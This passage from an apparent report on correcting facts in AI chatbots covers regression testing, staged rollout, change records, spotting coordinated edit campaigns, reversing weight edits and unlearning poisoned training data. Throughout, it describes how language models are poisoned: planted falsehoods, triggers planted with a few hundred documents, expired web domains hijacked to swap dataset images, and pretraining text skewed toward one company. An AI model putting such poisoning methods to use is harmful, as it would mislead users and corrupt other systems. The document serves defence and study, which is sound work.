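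Waiting also doesn't stop changes that look legitimate. Brazilek, Navas and Gnauck (*Small edits, large models*, 2026) studied 125 edits that a group called Pro-Animal Wikipedians made across 115 pages. The edits were factual, had sources and followed Wikipedia's rules. The researchers trained one copy of a small Llama model on these passages and another on unrelated Wikipedia text. The first copy was 32% better at predicting animal-welfare text, by a standard measure of prediction error. They didn't test what a chatbot would tell users. One of the researchers belongs to Pro-Animal Wikipedians. These edits weren't poisoning, but a group that patiently added plausible falsehoods with weak sources might also outlast a waiting period.

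### Testing the change

Before releasing a new version, the operator should ask it a set of questions and compare its answers with those of the previous version. Suppose the novelist's first book appeared in the autumn of 1999 and the operator has changed her birth date from 4 March 1971 to 14 March 1968.

| Test | Example | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | When was she born? | 14 March 1968, instead of the old date |
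| Rephrasing | Which year is on her birth certificate? | 1968 |
| Implied fact | How old was she when her first book came out? | 31, instead of 28 |
| Neighbouring fact | When was another novelist from her town born? | Same as before |
| Other facts about her | Which prizes has she won? | Same as before |

The neighbouring questions should cover people with similar names and people who really were born in 1971, since a change to the weights can also alter answers about them. The operator should run the tests with web search on and off and in every language the system supports.

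It should also repeat each question several times, because a model can give different answers to the same words. If the new version still gives the old date in 10% of its answers, asking once has a 10% chance of catching the problem, while asking 20 times has about an 88% chance.

General benchmarks can't replace these tests. If one question in a 10,000-question benchmark concerns the changed fact, getting it wrong lowers the score by 0.01 percentage points. For a model that scores about 62%, the score would vary by roughly half a point from one random set of 10,000 questions to another. A benchmark is still worth running after a change to the weights, because it can show that the whole model has become worse.

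Even well-chosen test questions can't show whether a correction is true, because the expected answers come from the request that the reviewer accepted. A false correction that works as intended will pass every test. For serious claims, a second person should therefore check the evidence without knowing the first reviewer's decision.

### Releasing to a few users first

The operator can then give the new version to a small group, such as 1% of users, for a day or two. If 1,000 people a day would read a planted falsehood after a full release, about ten a day will read it during the trial.

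However, ten readers are also less likely than 1,000 to report the false date. If one in every thousand readers who see it complains, the chance of at least one complaint is about 1% after ten readings and 63% after 1,000. A small trial is therefore good for finding problems that affect many conversations, such as slower answers or a ruined tone, but is unlikely to reveal one wrong fact about a little-known person.

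The operator can compensate by looking for errors itself. During the trial, it can repeat the test questions every day and search for real conversations that mention the changed fact. It should keep testing after full release, since a new web page or a later model update can bring back the old answer. It should decide in advance what will stop the release, such as any unexpected change in the system's answers about related facts.

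### A record of each change

An operator can't reliably reverse a change if it doesn't know what the change replaced. Wikipedia keeps this information for every edit. In an example from Wikimedia Enterprise, an edit to the article on the 2024 Summer Olympics comes with a version number, the editor's comment and name, the date the editor started and the number of edits they have made. A record for the novelist's correction needs more information, because a reviewer assessed the request before the change was made.

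| Item | Entry for the novelist |
|---|---|
| Who asked | The novelist, through an address the operator found on her publisher's site; she declared her interest |
| What they asked for | Change 4 March 1971 to 14 March 1968 |
| Evidence | Birth register extract with reference number, and the publisher's confirmation |
| Who decided | Reviewer's name, date, reasons and any disagreement with the model's recommendation |
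| What changed | One new document and two old pages removed from search, with the earlier versions saved |
| Test results | Answers from the old and new versions |
| How to reverse it | Delete the document, put the two pages back and rebuild the search index |
| Where copies went | Caches, training sets or other systems that took in the new document |

The last item is easy to forget, but if the operator later finds that the register extract was forged, it needs to know whether the date has already gone into a training set.

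The record should include a saved copy of any web page used as evidence, as well as the link, because the page may have changed by the time anyone checks it again. Carlini and colleagues showed the same weakness with a second attack, on image collections that consist of lists of web addresses. When the registration of a website's domain name expires, anyone can buy the name and put different images at the old addresses. For $60, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of the images in some of these collections.

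The proposed remedy was a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. A mismatch doesn't prove fraud. In one collection, only 1.1 million of the 2.9 million images still online matched their original hashes, and the rest often failed because the website had resized or otherwise altered the picture. A saved copy lets the reviewer see what changed.

Staff should be able to add to the record but not rewrite it. In Grokipedia's log, accepted edits later appeared as rejected, so the log would be of little use to someone trying to reverse them. The record also contains personal data, so the operator should keep identity documents separately and delete them once it no longer needs them.

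### Signs of a campaign

These records can help an operator notice when many requests come from one group. If a subject usually attracts one request a month and then gets thirty in a day, someone may have organised them. The increase may also be innocent, because the subject is in the news or a screenshot of the chatbot's mistake has spread online. Wikimedia marks articles about major breaking news because they attract many edits at once.

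Counting requests for each page can miss a campaign. The animal-welfare group made 125 edits on 115 pages, so most pages had only one. An operator would have to group requests by topic, or by the answer they would produce, to see the connection.

Shared wording is another sign, but honest people also use template letters from privacy groups, and dishonest people can ask a chatbot to phrase each request differently. The evidence cited is harder to vary, so the operator should also check whether the requests rely on the same source. For example, thirty differently worded letters that all cite one website created last week deserve a closer look.

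New accounts raise suspicion for the same reason, but an account's history can make an edit look more or less trustworthy than it is. The editor in the Olympics example had been active since October 2022 and had made 1,632 edits, and the edit's comment described simplifying a table cell. Wikimedia's software still gave the edit a 72% chance of being reversed. A high score should lead to a check, not an automatic refusal.

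When several signs of a campaign appear together, the operator can pause releases on that subject and have one reviewer examine all the requests. It should also re-examine corrections it has already accepted from the same accounts. Some of the corrections may be true, since a campaign can form around a real mistake, so the operator should judge each one on its evidence.

### How hard it is to undo each kind of change

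| Where the correction went | How to undo it | What can remain |
|---|---|---|
| Output filter | Remove the rule | Little, unless other products copied the rule |
| Retrieved documents | Delete the document or restore the old version | Other pages that repeated it, and cached answers |
| Assistant memory | Delete the note and the notes based on it | Copies in summaries or in other users' memories |
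| One fact edited in the weights | Restore the saved weights | Later edits that relied on it |
| Weights after preference tuning or other further training | Restore an earlier version, or repeat the training without the bad examples | Nothing from that update, but the operator also loses good changes |
| A model trained from scratch | Retrain it, or try to remove the effect of the bad examples | Effects of false examples that nobody found |

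Finding the document behind a wrong answer can take longer than deleting it. RAGOrigin (Zhang, Xin and colleagues) can trace a reported wrong answer to the documents that caused it. Saved versions of a model's weights are the best protection against a bad edit to them. If no earlier version was saved, the edit can sometimes still be reversed. The method by Youssef and colleagues restored the original answer after 63% to 94% of single-fact edits, depending on the model.

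Suppose an operator updates a model every week and discovers a bad batch of votes after eight weeks. Restoring the earlier version, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, would discard two months of improvements. The operator can avoid this by repeating all eight updates without those votes, but only if it has kept the training data for each one.

Ordinary further training may weaken a planted idea. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, mixed passages favouring one company over its rival into models' training text, then trained the models to follow instructions using data without such passages. A model with 65 million weights kept about 40% of the planted preference, while one with 709 million kept less than 15%. Both models are tiny by current standards, and a preference between two companies may fade more easily than a specific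 date.

### Removing the effect of known poisoned examples

If retraining costs too much, the operator can try machine unlearning, which adjusts a finished model to remove the influence of particular examples. One common method is to run training in reverse. Ordinary training changes the weights to reduce the model's error on each example, whereas this method changes them to increase its error on the poisoned examples:

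θ_new = θ_old + α × (sum of the gradients of the error on the poisoned examples)

Here θ stands for the weights and α for the step size. The gradient is the direction in which the error rises fastest. Ordinary training subtracts the gradient, while this method, called gradient ascent, adds it.

*Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026) applied gradient ascent to models that summarise text. It used at most 50 steps, each a tenth as large as in the earlier training. After every ten steps, it measured the quality of the model's summaries of 500 clean texts and restored the last saved version if quality had fallen below 95% of the original level. Removing about 1,000 poisoned examples took 30 to 40 minutes on one graphics processor, and a standard quality score that runs from 0 to 1 fell by less than 0.006.

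This takes less compute than retraining, but gradient ascent only makes the poisoned answer less likely. The model could become less likely to say that the novelist was born in 1971 without becoming more likely to say 1968. The operator would need to check the new answer and might have to add the true date separately.

Other results are less encouraging. Pawelczyk and colleagues (2025) gave unlearning methods a list of only poisoned examples, the easiest case for a defender. According to *The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs* (2026), the methods still often failed to remove the behaviour, across several kinds of attack and model. In tests on an image classifier, *MUBox* (2025) found that success depended heavily on the type of attack and its setting. One method could no longer preserve the model's accuracy when the number of examples to remove rose from 2,500 to 5,000.

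Operators will rarely have a complete list of the manipulated data. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) reports that existing methods get worse rapidly when the defender has identified less than 80% of it. Retraining from scratch doesn't solve this, because the new model learns from any poisoned examples still in the data. If an attacker planted 2,000 documents and the operator found 80% of them, 400 would remain, which is more than the 250 that were enough to plant a trigger in the experiments by Souly and colleagues.

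*Potion* (Schoepf and Foster, 2024) describes a method for cases where the defender knows only some of the poisoned examples. The method removed triggers better than an earlier one did and reduced the average loss of accuracy from 5.68% to 1.41%. These results don't show that it would restore a birth date that an attacker had changed, because a false fact planted without a trigger is harder to test for.

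Another option is to train the model on the truth, but whether this works may depend on whether the original true statements stayed in the training data. In the card-game experiment from *Misinformation Without Triggers*, false capitals had replaced the true ones. Compared with an equal amount of other training, corrective training lowered game accuracy by 27 to 72 percentage points more in the poisoned models than in clean ones. When the false statements had been added alongside the true ones, the corrected model still chose correctly 82.7% of the time. Corrective training also harmed clean Llama and Gemma models, so some of the damage can come from the training itself. These results are a good reason to keep true documents in the training data while they are in dispute.

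### How reviewer errors and delays add up

In a simplified, hypothetical example, an operator receives 10,000 correction requests a week. Of these, 200 (2%) are hostile and false, and the other 9,800 are honest and true. The reviewer accepts 5% of the hostile requests and 90% of the honest ones, which gives 10 false acceptances and 980 false refusals a week.

If people read each planted falsehood 1,000 times a day, the total number of readings is:

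hostile requests × share accepted × readings per day × days online

If the falsehoods stay online for 3 days, the number of readings is 200 × 0.05 × 1,000 × 3, or 30,000. If the operator takes 30 days to undo them, it is 300,000. The table shows how the number of readings from one week's requests changes with the reviewer's error rate and the delay.

| Hostile requests accepted | Falsehoods | Online for 1 day | Online for 3 days | Online for 30 days |
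|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2 | 2,000 | 6,000 | 60,000 |
| 5% | 10 | 10,000 | 30,000 | 300,000 |
| 20% | 40 | 40,000 | 120,000 | 1,200,000 |

Halving the error rate has the same effect as halving the delay, so the operator should work on whichever it can reduce by the larger factor at an acceptable cost. Starting from a 5% error rate and a 30-day delay, cutting the delay to 3 days prevents 270,000 readings, while cutting the error rate to 1% prevents 240,000. Once the delay is down to 3 days, cutting the error rate to 1% prevents 24,000 readings, while cutting the delay to one day instead prevents 20,000.

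Faster undoing has an advantage here because a stricter reviewer will probably refuse more honest people. If reducing the error rate to 1% meant accepting only 80% of honest requests, the operator would stop eight falsehoods each week but double its false refusals from 980 to 1,960.

The reviewer's error rate matters more when the harm comes quickly. If someone plants a false polling date the day before an election, removing it after 3 days is no better than after 30. The error rate also matters more when the operator can't fully undo a change, as when a model has been trained on the falsehood. In both cases, a waiting period or a second reviewer is worth the delay.

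However, delaying every correction would cause far more readings of wrong answers than it prevented in this example. The operator accepts 8,820 honest corrections a week. If people read each old error 1,000 times a day, as they do each planted falsehood, a one-day wait for all corrections causes 8.82 million extra readings of wrong answers. Even if the wait caught half of the ten planted falsehoods, it would prevent only 150,000 readings, assuming each falsehood would otherwise have stayed up for 30 days.

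False refusals do harm for the same reason. The 980 refused corrections leave errors that people read 980,000 times a day. If those errors and the ten planted falsehoods stayed online equally long, each planted falsehood would have to do 98 times as much harm as an ordinary error for the total harm to be equal. A false murder charge may do that much harm, but most wrong dates don't. If appeals reversed half of the refusals, people would read these errors 490,000 fewer times a day.
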